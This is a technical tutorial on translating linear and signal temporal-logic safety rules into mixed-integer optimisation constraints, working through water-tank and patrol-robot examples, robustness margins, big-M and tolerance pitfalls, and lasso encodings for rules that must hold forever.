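# Encoding temporal-logic safety specifications as mixed-integer constraints

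## What does a temporal-logic rule say, and what can an optimisation solver accept?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating rules about how a system behaves over time, such as "always stay below this limit" or "recharge within ten minutes of a low battery". Mathematical optimisation searches for the best plan among those that meet a set of constraints. Engineers combine the two when they want the best plan that also keeps such a rule. For linear models and a limited time span, they can translate the rule exactly into linear inequalities with some yes-or-no variables and give the result to standard optimisation software.

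A water tank has walls 10 metres high and holds water to a depth of 4 metres. The operator's rule is that the tank must never overflow and the level must reach 8 metres within three steps, where a step might be an hour. Software that only minimises the electricity bill will leave the pumps off. Checking each schedule against the rule afterwards would reject bad schedules but not produce a good one, so the operator needs to put the rule into the optimisation. Engineers can do this by writing the inequalities by hand for each problem, but *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) calls that approach "cumbersome and problem-specific". If the operator writes the rule in a formal language, a program can generate the inequalities instead.

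### Inequalities, whole numbers and bounds

The simplest input a solver accepts is a linear constraint set, which is a set of linear inequalities over real-valued variables. The rule "the tank never overflows" becomes four such inequalities, from x(0) ≤ 10 to x(3) ≤ 10, where x(t) is the level at step t. The solutions of a linear constraint set form one convex region (a polyhedron), so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Solvers can find the best point of such a region in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

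The other half of the rule requires the level to be at least 8 metres at step 1, step 2 or step 3. Plans with levels 4, 9, 5, 5 and 4, 5, 9, 5 both satisfy this, but their average, 4, 7, 7, 5, does not. Any set of linear constraints that allows two plans also allows their average, so linear constraints alone cannot express the rule. The solver also needs a variable to record which step is chosen to meet the requirement.

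A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear (or, more generally, convex) constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, usually binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. In the linear case, the task is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, with lower and upper limits on each variable and a list of the variables that must be whole. Letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 gives an easier problem called the relaxation. Every solution of the original problem is also a solution of the relaxation, so the minimum value in the relaxation is never higher than in the original, and if the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original.

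Branch and bound, the search method at the core of today's solvers, relies on those two facts. Suppose the operator has two pumps and can only switch each on or off for a whole step. Pump A adds 6 units of water and costs 9. Pump B adds 4 units and costs 8. The tank needs at least 4 units and has room for 9. With binary variables a and b, the problem is to minimise 9a + 8b subject to 4 ≤ 6a + 4b ≤ 9. The relaxation runs pump A at two thirds, for a cost of 6, so no real schedule costs less than 6. The solver then branches on a, the variable with the fractional value. With a = 0, the relaxation gives b = 1 at a cost of 8, which is a real schedule. With a = 1, the cost is at least 9, so the solver discards that case and has proved that 8 is the optimum.

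Suppose the tank now needs at least 7 units. The relaxation still has solutions, such as running both pumps at 80%. But with b = 0, pump A alone adds at most 6 units, and with b = 1 the total is either 4, which is too little, or 10, which overflows. No case works, so the operator has a proof that no schedule exists, which trial and error would not have provided.

Solvers handle large problems the same way, on a tree of cases. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) lists the conditions under which a solver stops exploring a branch: its relaxation has no solution, the relaxation's cost is at least that of the best schedule so far, or the relaxation's solution already has whole numbers where it needs them. During the search, the solver tracks the cost of the best schedule so far and a lower bound from the relaxations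 of the open branches. The tutorial *Learning to optimize* (2024) describes the search as the convergence of these two figures. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, because n of them allow 2ⁿ combinations. The method is practical only when the bounds eliminate nearly all of these combinations early.

### From true-or-false steps to signals with deadlines

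*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed temporal reasoning as a way to verify computer programs, including programs that run in parallel. Linear temporal logic (LTL) grew out of this proposal. Its formulas are true or false at each step of an infinite sequence. They are built from basic statements, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", using "and", "or", "not" and the temporal operators "next" and "until". "Next p" holds at a step if p holds at the following step. "p until q" holds at a step if q holds then or at some later step, and p holds from the current step until just before q does. The two most common temporal operators are defined from "until". "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p".

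Nesting temporal operators gives a range of rules. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses the example of a robot on an office floor. "Always eventually kitchen" requires the robot to keep returning to the kitchen forever. "Eventually always" means that from some point on, a statement holds permanently. "Always (request implies eventually response)" requires the robot to answer every request. None of these rules sets a deadline, so a robot satisfies the last one however late it answers.

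Signal temporal logic (STL) differs from LTL in that its basic statements concern real-valued signals and its operators carry time bounds, so a rule can set deadlines. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced STL for checking recorded or simulated signals against a rule. A later paper by Maler and Ničković gives a typical example from circuit design, in which the size of a signal must stay below 6 at all times, and whenever a trigger rises, the signal must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

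The basic statement in STL is a predicate, a condition on the signal at one moment, of the form μ(x) ≥ 0 for some function μ. For the tank, "no overflow" is 10 − x ≥ 0 and "at the target" is x − 8 ≥ 0. The grammar is short. A formula φ is one of the following:

- a predicate μ(x) ≥ 0
- not φ₁
- φ₁ and φ₂
- φ₁ until φ₂, with a time interval from a to b

"Or", "implies", "eventually" and "always" are abbreviations, as in LTL, and the last two inherit the interval. "Eventually φ between a and b" holds at time t if φ holds at some moment between t + a and t + b, and "always" requires φ at every moment in that window. Many papers write F (or a diamond) for "eventually", G (or a box) for "always" and U for "until". The tank rule is then

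G (10 − x ≥ 0) and F (x − 8 ≥ 0), both over steps 0 to 3.

When temporal operators are nested, the upper ends of their time intervals add up. Raman and colleagues give the example of "always, from 0 to 10, eventually, from 1 to 6 later, φ", whose truth depends on the signal up to time 16. That sum is the least number of steps a plan must cover to be sure of determining whether it satisfies the formula, and it sets the horizon, the number of time steps in the optimisation.

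On a finite grid of time steps, "always" is an "and" over all the steps in its range, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. This is why Raman and colleagues can say that STL over discrete steps is formally equivalent to LTL, once you replace times with step numbers and predicates with true-or-false variables. They still prefer STL, partly because a rule in minutes and metres is easier to read and does not change when the engineer picks a finer time step.

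Conventions differ slightly between papers. Raman and colleagues count a predicate as true only when μ is strictly positive, while most others include zero. They also require the first condition of "until" to hold at the moment the second becomes true, which the LTL definition above does not. Under their definition, "keep the pump on until the level reaches 8" means the pump must still be on at the step when the level reaches 8.

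### Robustness by hand

A true-or-false verdict is a poor guide to how good a plan is. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, introduced the measure that most later work uses. The robustness ρ of a formula is a number that is positive when the signal satisfies the formula, negative when the signal violates it, and larger in size the clearer the case. It follows the structure of the formula:

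- for a predicate, ρ is the value μ(x(t))
- "not" changes the sign
- "and" takes the minimum of the two values, "or" the maximum
- "always" takes the minimum over its window, "eventually" the maximum

Here is the calculation for a plan that takes the tank through levels 4, 7, 8.5 and 6.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level x(t) | 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Room below the rim, 10 − x(t) | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
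| Height above target, x(t) − 8 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 |

"Never overflow" is an "always", so its robustness is the minimum of the second line of figures, 1.5. "Reach 8 metres" is an "eventually", so its robustness is the maximum of the third line, 0.5. The whole rule joins them with "and", so its robustness is the smaller of the two values, 0.5. In this example, robustness is a margin in metres, so the rule would still hold if every level turned out up to 0.4 metres higher or lower than planned. The earlier averaged plan (4, 7, 7, 5) has a robustness of −1 because it misses the target by a metre.

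"Until" combines both operations. Each candidate moment t₁ in the window gets a score, which is the smaller of the second condition's robustness at t₁ and the first condition's worst robustness from the start up to t₁. The robustness of the whole rule is the highest of these scores. On the same signal, the rule "the level stays at 3.7 or above until it reaches 8" has a positive score only at step 2, where the second condition has a margin of 0.5 and the first condition's worst margin so far is 0.3 (at step 0). The rule's robustness is therefore 0.3.

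A single step often determines the score. Lowering the level at step 1 from 7 to 5 leaves the tank rule's score at 0.5. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026) call this locality in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*. It hinders methods that improve a plan by following gradients, because the gradient doesn't indicate how to change most steps.

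### The planning problem

Most of the literature on mixed-integer methods for STL solves some version of one problem. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, state it in a standard form. The system has a state x(t) and an input u(t), which the planner chooses, and moves according to

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where A and B are fixed matrices. The initial state is known, states and inputs must stay within convex limits, and the formula must have robustness of at least zero. The objective adds up a quadratic cost over the horizon, x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t) at each step, and subtracts the robustness. With Q and R at zero the planner looks for the most robust plan, and larger values shift the balance towards cheapness. In their test problems the system is a small robot on a plane, whose state is its position and velocity and whose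 input is its acceleration, with limits of 1 metre per second and 0.5 metres per second squared.

Without the formula, this is an ordinary convex problem. For the tank, let u(t) be the net inflow, pumping less consumption, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and let the objective be to minimise the sum of the squared inflows. The "eventually" allows a choice of when to reach 8 metres. Step 0 is impossible because the level is 4. Reaching the target at step 1 takes an inflow of 4 and gives an objective value of 16. Two inflows of 2 reach it at step 2 with a value of 8, and three inflows of 4/3 reach it at step 3 with a value of about 5.3. Each case is a small convex problem, and the solver must choose among them. Here one can list them all, but with several rules and a hundred steps there are too many to list, so the solver relies on branch and bound.

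The plan that minimises the objective only just reaches 8 metres, so its robustness is exactly zero. A planner who wants more safety can require a robustness of 1, which puts the level at 9 metres at step 3 and raises the objective value to about 8.3. Robustness cannot exceed 1, because a level above 9 metres is less than 1 metre below the rim.

### What the guarantee covers

A planning method is sound if every plan it returns obeys the formula, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Kurtz and Lin prove that their mixed-integer encoding is sound and complete and that it finds the best plan. Many faster methods are sound but not complete, so when they fail, the engineer cannot tell whether no plan exists or the search missed one. The planning problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no sound and complete method can solve every instance in polynomial time.

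These words apply to the problem as the engineer wrote it down, with its matrices, time grid and horizon. If the town draws more water than the model allows for, a proven schedule can leave the tank short. If the horizon ends at step 3, the tank may overflow at step 4. In the basic version of the problem, Raman and colleagues also assume that the planner observes the full state and knows all outside disturbances in advance. They relax this by re-solving the problem at each step and applying only the first input.

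The time grid causes a subtler problem, because the solver checks the rule only at the samples and can miss violations between them. Malik (2026), in *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair*, gives the example of a vehicle that must keep a coordinate at 25 metres or more. At one sample it is at the limit, drifting back at 0.1 metres per second while accelerating forward at 1 metre per second squared. At the next sample, 0.2 seconds later, it is at 25 metres again, but halfway between the two it is at 24.995. In Malik's main set of drone tests, 30 of 54 runs of a mixed-integer procedure finished, and 26 of the 30 plans violated the formula in continuous time. The violations that Malik reports in detail are of a few millimetres, and they arise because an optimiser tends to push plans right up to the limit. A small safety margin in the predicates would probably remove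 many of them. Malik was also comparing the mixed-integer procedure with a rival method, on problems that Malik chose.

Sampling can also cause a valid path to be rejected. Uzun and Açıkmeşe point out that a vehicle may pass through its target between two samples, so the path satisfies "eventually" but fails the rule when it is checked only at the samples. With coarse sampling, a method that is sound and complete for the sampled problem can therefore be neither sound nor complete for the physical one.

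Solvers also work with rounded numbers and small tolerances, and commercial ones stop by default when the two bounds are within 0.01% to 0.0001% of each other. Hoen and Gleixner rechecked the decisions of the academic solver SCIP in exact arithmetic, on 57 easy problems and 50 that earlier researchers had picked for their numerical difficulty. In the overwhelming majority of cases every decision was correct, and the errors on hard problems typically touched fewer than ten branches. However, they ran SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound search, so the result is weaker evidence about commercial solvers with all their extra features switched on. These inaccuracies matter little for a water tank but do matter for a claim of proof, and checking the final plan exactly against the formula takes little computation.

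Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals, also aims for proof relative to a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the family by a world model, a formal safety specification and a verifier that certifies that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. It includes probabilistic temporal logics among the possible specification languages. Operations researchers have long written constraints about time and used solvers to prove results about them, which raises the question of whether such specifications are new to optimisation.

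## How is a signal temporal logic formula turned into mixed-integer constraints?

An STL formula combines a few kinds of operators. A small set of linear constraints can express each kind, so a program can translate a formula part by part. Raman and colleagues first published this translation in 2014. They adapted it from bounded model checking, a technique that searches a system's runs up to a fixed length for errors.

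A small tank is enough to show every step. It starts empty, and its pump adds at most 1 metre of water per step. The operator wants to pump as little as possible over three steps. The rule is that the level must reach 2 metres at some step from 1 to 3 and never exceed 2.5 metres. In symbols, the rule is

F (x − 2 ≥ 0) over steps 1 to 3, and G (2.5 − x ≥ 0) over steps 0 to 3.

### Reducing the formula to "and" and "or"

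The program first computes the horizon by adding up the upper ends of nested time intervals, as before. Where "and", "or" or "until" joins two parts, it uses the longer of their horizons, as in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (Sadraddini and Belta, 2015). Both halves of the tank rule have horizon 3, so the plan must include the levels x(0) to x(3). A longer rule might require that for 20 steps, whenever the level is below 3 metres, it must rise to 6 metres within 5 steps and stay there for 2 more. Its horizon is 20 + 5 + 2 = 27.

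The program then unrolls the formula, which means writing it as "ands" and "ors" of predicates at particular steps. The tank rule becomes

(x(1) ≥ 2 or x(2) ≥ 2 or x(3) ≥ 2) and (x(0) ≤ 2.5 and x(1) ≤ 2.5 and x(2) ≤ 2.5 and x(3) ≤ 2.5).

"Until" becomes an "or" over the steps at which its second condition might come true. For example, "p until q" over steps 0 to 2 means that q holds at step 0, or p holds at step 0 and q at step 1, or p holds at steps 0 and 1 and q at step 2.

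Any "not" in the formula now applies to an "and", an "or" or a predicate, and the program pushes it down to the predicates. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", and "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B". When "not" reaches a predicate, the program changes the predicate's sign, so "not (x − 2 ≥ 0)" becomes 2 − x ≥ 0. The exact negation of x ≥ 2 is x < 2, so the new predicate wrongly includes x = 2. Sadraddini and Belta accept this and count a robustness of zero as satisfying the formula. A formula without any remaining "not" is in positive normal form. Sadraddini and Belta (2017) point out in *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* that this restriction does not reduce expressive power, because every temporal logic formula has an equivalent in which "not" applies only to predicates. The conversion adds predicates when a formula uses both a predicate and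 its negation, but it at most doubles their number.

Moving a "not" inward to the predicates can turn an "and" into an "or", which makes the problem harder. For example, a robot is inside a rectangular obstacle when it satisfies four inequalities at once. To stay outside, it must violate at least one of them by being to the left, to the right, above or below. "Always avoid the obstacle" therefore contains a four-way "or" at every time step. Predicates under a "not" must also be linear. Kurtz and Lin allow curved regions such as ellipses as targets but not as obstacles, because the outside of an ellipse is not convex.

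### Truth variables and their constraints

The program now attaches a truth variable z, between 0 and 1, to each subformula at each step where it matters. Repeated occurrences of a subformula at the same step share one variable. Written out in full, the 27-step rule above has 399 predicates but only 118 different subformulas, counting each step separately.

For a predicate μ(x(t)) ≥ 0, the link between the level and the truth variable is a big-M constraint:

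μ(x(t)) ≥ −M(1 − z).

When z = 1, the constraint becomes μ ≥ 0, so the predicate must hold. When z = 0, it becomes μ ≥ −M, which every possible plan satisfies if M is large enough. The right M is therefore the size of the worst violation that the limits on the state allow, and without such limits no M is large enough.

The remaining constraints link each subformula's variable to the variables of its parts. In this table, the one-sided encoding uses only the middle column, and the two-sided encoding uses the middle and right columns.

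| Subformula | If z = 1, the subformula holds | If z = 0, it does not |
|---|---|---|
| predicate μ ≥ 0 | μ ≥ −M(1 − z) | μ ≤ Mz − ε |
| "and" of m parts | z ≤ zᵢ for every part i | z ≥ z₁ + … + zₘ − (m − 1) |
| "or" of m parts | z ≤ z₁ + … + zₘ | z ≥ zᵢ for every part i |
| "not" | (pushed down beforehand) | z = 1 − z₁, which covers both directions |

"Always" uses the "and" row, with one part for each step in its window, and "eventually" uses the "or" row. The last constraint sets the root variable, which represents the whole formula, to 1.

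*Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning for teams of drones, encodes "p until q" with a binary variable β for each step at which q might come true. A β can be 1 only if q holds at its step and p holds at all earlier ones, and "p until q" holds if at least one β is 1. For a window from 0 to 100, this takes 5,050 constraints on p alone. Raman and colleagues avoid most of these with a recursive encoding, in which "p until q" holds at a step if q holds there, or if p holds there and "p until q" holds at the next step.

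The recursion does not enforce the paper's stricter definition of "until", which requires p to still hold when q becomes true. For example, if the pump must stay on until the level reaches its target, a plan that switches the pump off at exactly that step can satisfy the constraints but violate the definition.

### Why "and" is free and "or" is not

If the root is an "and" and its variable is 1, the constraints z ≤ zᵢ force every part's variable to 1, so the program can drop those variables and impose the parts directly. Linear predicates imposed together form a set of linear constraints, so no binary variables are needed. Raman and colleagues prove this for the part of STL that uses only predicates, negated predicates, "and" and "always". If planning without the rule is a linear program, so is planning with it.

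The constraint z ≤ z₁ + … + zₘ encodes "or" correctly only if the variables on the right are binary. If the solver could set the three variables for "the level is at least 2" to one third each, they would add up to 1 and satisfy the constraint. With M = 2, each big-M constraint would then require only x(t) ≥ 2/3, so a tank whose level never rose above 67 centimetres would count as having reached 2 metres. With binary variables, at least one must equal 1, so the level must be at least 2 metres at that step.

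### The tank in full

In the one-sided encoding, the tank problem has three binary variables, a₁, a₂ and a₃, where aₜ = 1 means that the level is at least 2 metres at step t. All other truth variables can be continuous: b₀ to b₃ for the upper limit at each step, e for "eventually", g for "always" and r for the root. The task is to minimise u(0) + u(1) + u(2) subject to the following constraints:

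- the tank: x(0) = 0, x(1) = x(0) + u(0), x(2) = x(1) + u(1), x(3) = x(2) + u(2)
- the pump: 0 ≤ u(0) ≤ 1, 0 ≤ u(1) ≤ 1, 0 ≤ u(2) ≤ 1
- the target: x(1) − 2 ≥ −2(1 − a₁), x(2) − 2 ≥ −2(1 − a₂), x(3) − 2 ≥ −2(1 − a₃)
- the limit: 2.5 − x(0) ≥ −0.5(1 − b₀), 2.5 − x(1) ≥ −0.5(1 − b₁), 2.5 − x(2) ≥ −0.5(1 − b₂), 2.5 − x(3) ≥ −0.5(1 − b₃)
- "eventually": e ≤ a₁ + a₂ + a₃
- "always": g ≤ b₀, g ≤ b₁, g ≤ b₂, g ≤ b₃
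- the "and" that joins the two halves: r ≤ e, r ≤ g
- the root: r = 1
- ranges: a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 0 or 1, and all other truth variables lie between 0 and 1.

The level always lies between 0 and 3 metres, so it can miss the target by at most 2 metres and exceed the limit by at most 0.5 metres. These are the two values of M.

Since r = 1, e, g and every b must also be 1. The limit becomes x(t) ≤ 2.5 at every step, the target constraints become x(t) ≥ 2aₜ, and "eventually" becomes a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 1. With a₁ = 1, there is no solution, because the pump can add only 1 metre by step 1. With a₂ = 1, the pump must run fully for the first two steps, so the inputs add up to at least 2. With a₃ = 1, the three inputs must also add up to at least 2. The optimum is therefore 2, and one plan that achieves it takes the level through 0, 1, 2 and 2.

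The level in this tank never falls, so it reaches 2 metres at some step if and only if x(3) ≥ 2. That single inequality can replace all three binary variables. The translation does not find such shortcuts, but an engineer might, and solvers find some when they simplify a problem before the search.

The two-sided encoding of the same rule needs a binary variable for each predicate at each step where the rule uses it, seven in all. It can express "not" directly, which the one-sided encoding cannot. In the one-sided version, z = 0 leaves the level unconstrained, so it does not mean the predicate is false. If the rule were "not (x ≥ 2)" and the program encoded it as 1 − z = 1, the solver could set z to 0 and fill the tank to 3 metres. Positive normal form prevents this because making one part of the formula false can never make the whole formula true.

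Sadraddini and Belta used positive normal form differently in their two papers. Their 2015 paper kept constraints in both directions and used the form because it ensures that raising any predicate's value never lowers the formula's robustness, so one can plan for disturbances by replacing every predicate value with its worst case. Kurtz and Lin keep only one direction, and credit the idea partly to Sadraddini and Belta's later work.

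### Why the translation is exact

The one-sided encoding is sound. Induction on the formula, from the predicates up to the root, shows that a subformula holds whenever its variable equals 1. For a predicate, the big-M constraint enforces the predicate when z = 1. If an "and" has the value 1, so do all its parts, and they all hold by the induction hypothesis. If an "or" has the value 1, its parts' variables add up to at least 1. Since they are binary, at least one equals 1, and that part holds. The root has the value 1, so the whole formula holds.

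The encoding is complete, meaning that every plan that obeys the formula meets the constraints when each truth variable is 1 if its subformula holds and 0 if not. Every true predicate meets its constraint, and every false one does too if M is large enough. If an "and" holds, so do all its parts, and if an "or" holds, so does at least one of its parts, so those constraints are also met. The whole formula holds, so the root variable is 1, as required. Therefore, if the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, no valid plan exists.

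In a solution, a variable can be 0 even when its subformula holds. In the plan 0, 1, 2, 2, for example, the solver may set a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 0, although the level is also 2 metres at step 3. Kurtz and Lin note that this does no harm. Paul and colleagues use a two-sided encoding and prove that it makes z = 1 if and only if the subformula holds.

### Planning for a margin

The optimal plan for the tank has a robustness of exactly zero, which is typical. Sadraddini and Belta simulated a system that had to swing back and forth between two regions. Without disturbances, the optimal plan had zero robustness at all times. With small random disturbances, a planner that ignored them sometimes violated the requirement.

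To plan for a margin, Kurtz and Lin add a single variable ρ and change the predicate constraint to

ρ ≤ μ(x(t)) + M(1 − z),

with ρ ≥ 0, and the solver maximises ρ. Each predicate whose z is 1 limits ρ to its own margin, so ρ can be at most the smallest of these margins. The solver chooses the alternatives in each "or" that make this smallest margin as large as possible. This matches the definition of robustness, so the largest ρ is the robustness of the best plan. For the tank, the best level at step 3 is 2.25 metres, which is 0.25 above the target and 0.25 below the limit, so ρ = 0.25. M has to grow from 2 to 2.25 for the target, because the constraint must now leave room for ρ as well. If the objective is the total input minus w times ρ, the answer depends on the weight w. Each extra centimetre of margin costs one centimetre of pumping, so any w below 1 gives a total of 2, and any w above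 1 gives 2.25.

Raman and colleagues had earlier computed the exact robustness of every subformula. This requires binary variables even for "and", with one per part to record which part has the smallest value. Each "or" uses a similar set. This version can be much slower to solve than their true-or-false encoding. They compared the two on four short formulas, with 30 time steps and a trivial system in which the planner sets the signal directly. For the first three formulas, solving either version took a fraction of a second, less time than generating the constraints. The fourth formula nested two "eventually" conditions inside another. The true-or-false version took 0.2 seconds to solve and the robust version took 239 seconds, although it had little more than twice as many constraints.

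Robustness also helps when no plan satisfies the rule. If the pump could add only half a metre per step, the highest possible level would be 1.5 metres, and the problem would have no solution. Sadraddini and Belta add a slack variable ζ ≥ 0 to every predicate value and penalize it heavily in the objective. The solver then finds the plan that violates the rule least, here with ζ = 0.5. Because their formulas are in positive normal form, a large enough ζ always makes the rule satisfiable.

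### What goes wrong in practice

The proof assumes a suitable M, exact arithmetic and a long enough horizon. Each assumption can fail without any error message.

If M is too small, the constraints exclude valid plans. With M = 1 instead of 2 in the target constraints, a step with aₜ = 0 still requires the level to be at least 1 metre. The plan 0, 2/3, 4/3, 2 is valid and has the optimal cost, but it violates these constraints. With M = 0.5, the level would have to be 1.5 metres at step 1, which the pump cannot reach, so the solver reports that no plan exists. That report doesn't show whether the rule or the value of M is the cause. The best protection is to calculate M from the limits on the state and test the constraints on a plan known to be valid.

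A very large M causes the opposite failure, because solvers accept numbers that are only nearly whole. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, part of the manual for the widely used commercial solver Gurobi, states that by default a binary variable may be off by 0.00001 and a constraint by 0.000001. If the engineer sets M to 1,000,000, the solver can choose a₃ = 0.999998 and a₁ = 0.000002, which add up to 1 and both count as whole numbers. The target constraint at step 3 then becomes x(3) ≥ 2 − 1,000,000 × 0.000002, or x(3) ≥ 0. The solver can leave the pump off, report a cost of 0 and present the plan as valid. With M = 2, the same tolerance lets the level fall short by at most 0.02 millimetres.

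Signs of this problem include an objective value that looks too good and binary variables with values such as 0.999998. Gurobi calls the effect "trickle flow" and recommends the smallest possible M. Tightening the tolerances to a billionth does not reliably fix it, because rounding errors may then make the solver treat a variable that is almost 1 as 0. Many solvers accept indicator constraints, which enforce "if z = 1, then the predicate holds" without any M. According to the manual, these can be more accurate but often take longer to solve. M also affects solving speed, even when it is small enough to be safe.

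Strict inequalities also cause problems. If the level had to be strictly above 2 metres, no plan would be optimal, because 2.01 metres is better than 2.1, 2.001 is better than 2.01, and so on. Gurobi rejects strict inequalities for this reason and because of rounding. The usual remedy is to require μ ≥ ε for some small ε. This has no effect if ε is smaller than the solver's tolerances, according to *Strict inequalities* from YALMIP, the modelling tool that Raman and colleagues used.

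If ε is larger, the two-sided encoding leaves a gap. In the version by Raman and colleagues, z = 1 requires μ ≥ ε and z = 0 requires μ ≤ −ε, so μ can never lie strictly between −ε and ε, even at steps that don't affect whether the plan satisfies the formula. With ε = 0.1, the tank plan 0, 1, 2, 2.2 fails because the level at step 2 falls in the gap, although step 3 satisfies the rule by more than ε. The version by Paul and colleagues has a gap only on the negative side, and they assume that no plan enters it. An engineer can detect the problem by halving ε and checking whether the cost or the verdict changes. The one-sided encoding needs no ε, as long as a value of exactly zero counts as satisfying the predicate.

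If a plan is shorter than the formula's horizon, the result depends on the software. Suppose the tank plan covers only steps 0 to 2. The constraints of Raman and colleagues cut each window off at the last step, so "eventually" becomes stricter and "always" becomes weaker, because nothing limits the level at step 3. Paul and colleagues count "eventually" as false if its window extends past the end, and "always" as true. Under their convention, the solver would find no plan for the tank, although the level can reach 2 metres at step 2. If the rule consisted only of the upper limit, the solver would accept every plan, including one that breaks the limit before the end. A planning program can prevent both errors by computing the horizon first and refusing to run with fewer steps.

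With any encoding, the engineer can check the returned plan in a few lines of code. The check should take only the inputs from the solver, ignoring the truth variables, then recompute the states from the model and evaluate the robustness from its definition. The inputs 1, 1, 0 give levels 0, 1, 2 and 2. The target's margins at steps 1 to 3 are −1, 0 and 0, with a maximum of 0. The limit's margins are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a minimum of 0.5. The rule's robustness is the smaller of the two, 0, so the plan just passes. The plan that leaves the pump off has a robustness of −2.

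Rounding may turn the 0 into, say, −0.000001, so it helps to plan for a level of 2.001 metres and check against 2. The check would also expose a program whose "until" differs from the definition, if the engineer writes the check separately from the encoder. It cannot show that M is too small, because the plans that remain are valid, and there is nothing to check when the solver reports that no plan exists. In that case the engineer can re-solve with a larger M or with indicator constraints and see whether a plan appears.

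## How can a finite program enforce a rule that must hold for ever?

The time bounds in an STL rule determine its horizon, but many LTL rules have no time bounds. One is the patrol rule "keep visiting A and B", or

G F A and G F B.

A finite record of a robot's movements is not enough to determine whether it obeys this rule, because the robot may later stop visiting the two sites or start visiting them. A mixed-integer program has finitely many variables, so it can describe only finitely many steps.

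The usual solution is to make the plan end in a state that the robot has already been in. If the robot's state at step 6 equals its state at step 2, it can repeat steps 3 to 6 for ever with the same inputs. An infinite path made of a finite start and an endlessly repeated loop is called a lasso. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (Biere, Heljanko and colleagues, 2006) defines a lasso by two numbers, k and l. The plan has steps 0 to k, the state at step k equals the state at step l − 1, and steps l to k repeat.

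### Why lassos are enough for a finite system

If the system has finitely many states, like a robot that moves between rooms, searching only for lassos can't exclude every valid plan, though it could if there were infinitely many. Suppose that some infinite path visits A and B infinitely often. Only finitely many states lie in A, so the path returns to at least one of them, s, infinitely often. The part of the path from one visit to s, through B, to a later visit to s is a loop that contains both sites, and the path before it provides the start.

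For other formulas, the robot's state alone is not enough, because the robot can return to the same room with different duties outstanding, such as an unanswered request. A Büchi automaton keeps track of these duties. It is a finite graph that reads a path step by step and accepts it if the reading passes through certain marked states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has such an automaton. The robot and the automaton together still have finitely many combined states, so the same argument applies. *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (Rahmani and O'Kane, 2020) proves a similar result for planning with one strict rule and several rules that the robot may break for a penalty. If any valid path exists, at least one of the best paths is a lasso, though others may never settle into a repeating pattern.

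A rule that requires a robot to patrol forever always needs a loop, but some rules don't. Once a robot has reached its goal, it has satisfied "eventually goal" whatever it does next, and Biere and colleagues allow the solver to choose no loop in such cases.

### A patrol in six steps

A corridor is 5 metres long. Site A is the part with x ≤ 1, and site B is the part with x ≥ 3. The robot starts on its charger at the 5-metre mark and moves at most 1 metre per step. The program plans steps 0 to 6. It has a binary variable aₜ for "at A at step t", another, bₜ, for "at B at step t", and six loop selectors l₁ to l₆, where lⱼ = 1 means that the loop starts at step j. The constraints on the path are:

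- the robot: x(0) = 5, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), −1 ≤ u(t) ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x(t) ≤ 5
- the sites: x(t) ≤ 1 + 4(1 − aₜ), x(t) ≥ 3 − 3(1 − bₜ)
- one loop: l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅ + l₆ = 1
- closing the loop, for each j from 1 to 6: −5(1 − lⱼ) ≤ x(6) − x(j−1) ≤ 5(1 − lⱼ)

If l₃ = 1, the last line forces x(6) = x(2). It adds no restriction for the other values of j, because no two points in the corridor are more than 5 metres apart. In a model with velocity, the entire state must match, including the velocity, because otherwise repeating the inputs would not repeat the loop.

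The rule needs a truth variable for each subformula at each step. Let aₜ and fₜ be the variables for A and "eventually A" at step t. Over a finite stretch, the recursive constraint from the STL translation, fₜ ≤ aₜ + fₜ₊₁, works. After step 6 the robot returns to the start of the loop, so a natural final constraint is that f₆ is at most a₆ plus the value of f at the loop start.

This version is wrong. Suppose the robot never leaves its charger. Its position is 5 at every step, so x(6) = x(5) and the solver can set l₆ = 1, which makes step 6 the whole loop. The final constraint becomes f₆ ≤ a₆ + f₆, which holds for any value of f₆. The solver can then set every f to 1, and the program accepts "always eventually A" for a robot that never visits A. If the objective is to move as little as possible, this solution is optimal. The constraint allows f₆ = 1 on the grounds that a visit is due later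 in the loop, but the only later step is step 6 itself. Biere and colleagues show the same fault in a naive encoding of "eventually", using a system with a single state. "Always p" doesn't have this problem, because p must still be true at every step of the loop even when the reasoning is circular.

The correction is a second set of variables that cannot look past the last step. Let gₜ stand for "A at this step or later, but no later than step 6":

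- g₆ ≤ a₆
- gₜ ≤ aₜ + gₜ₊₁ for t from 1 to 5
- f₆ ≤ a₆ + q₁ + q₂ + … + q₆, where qⱼ ≤ lⱼ and qⱼ ≤ gⱼ for each j

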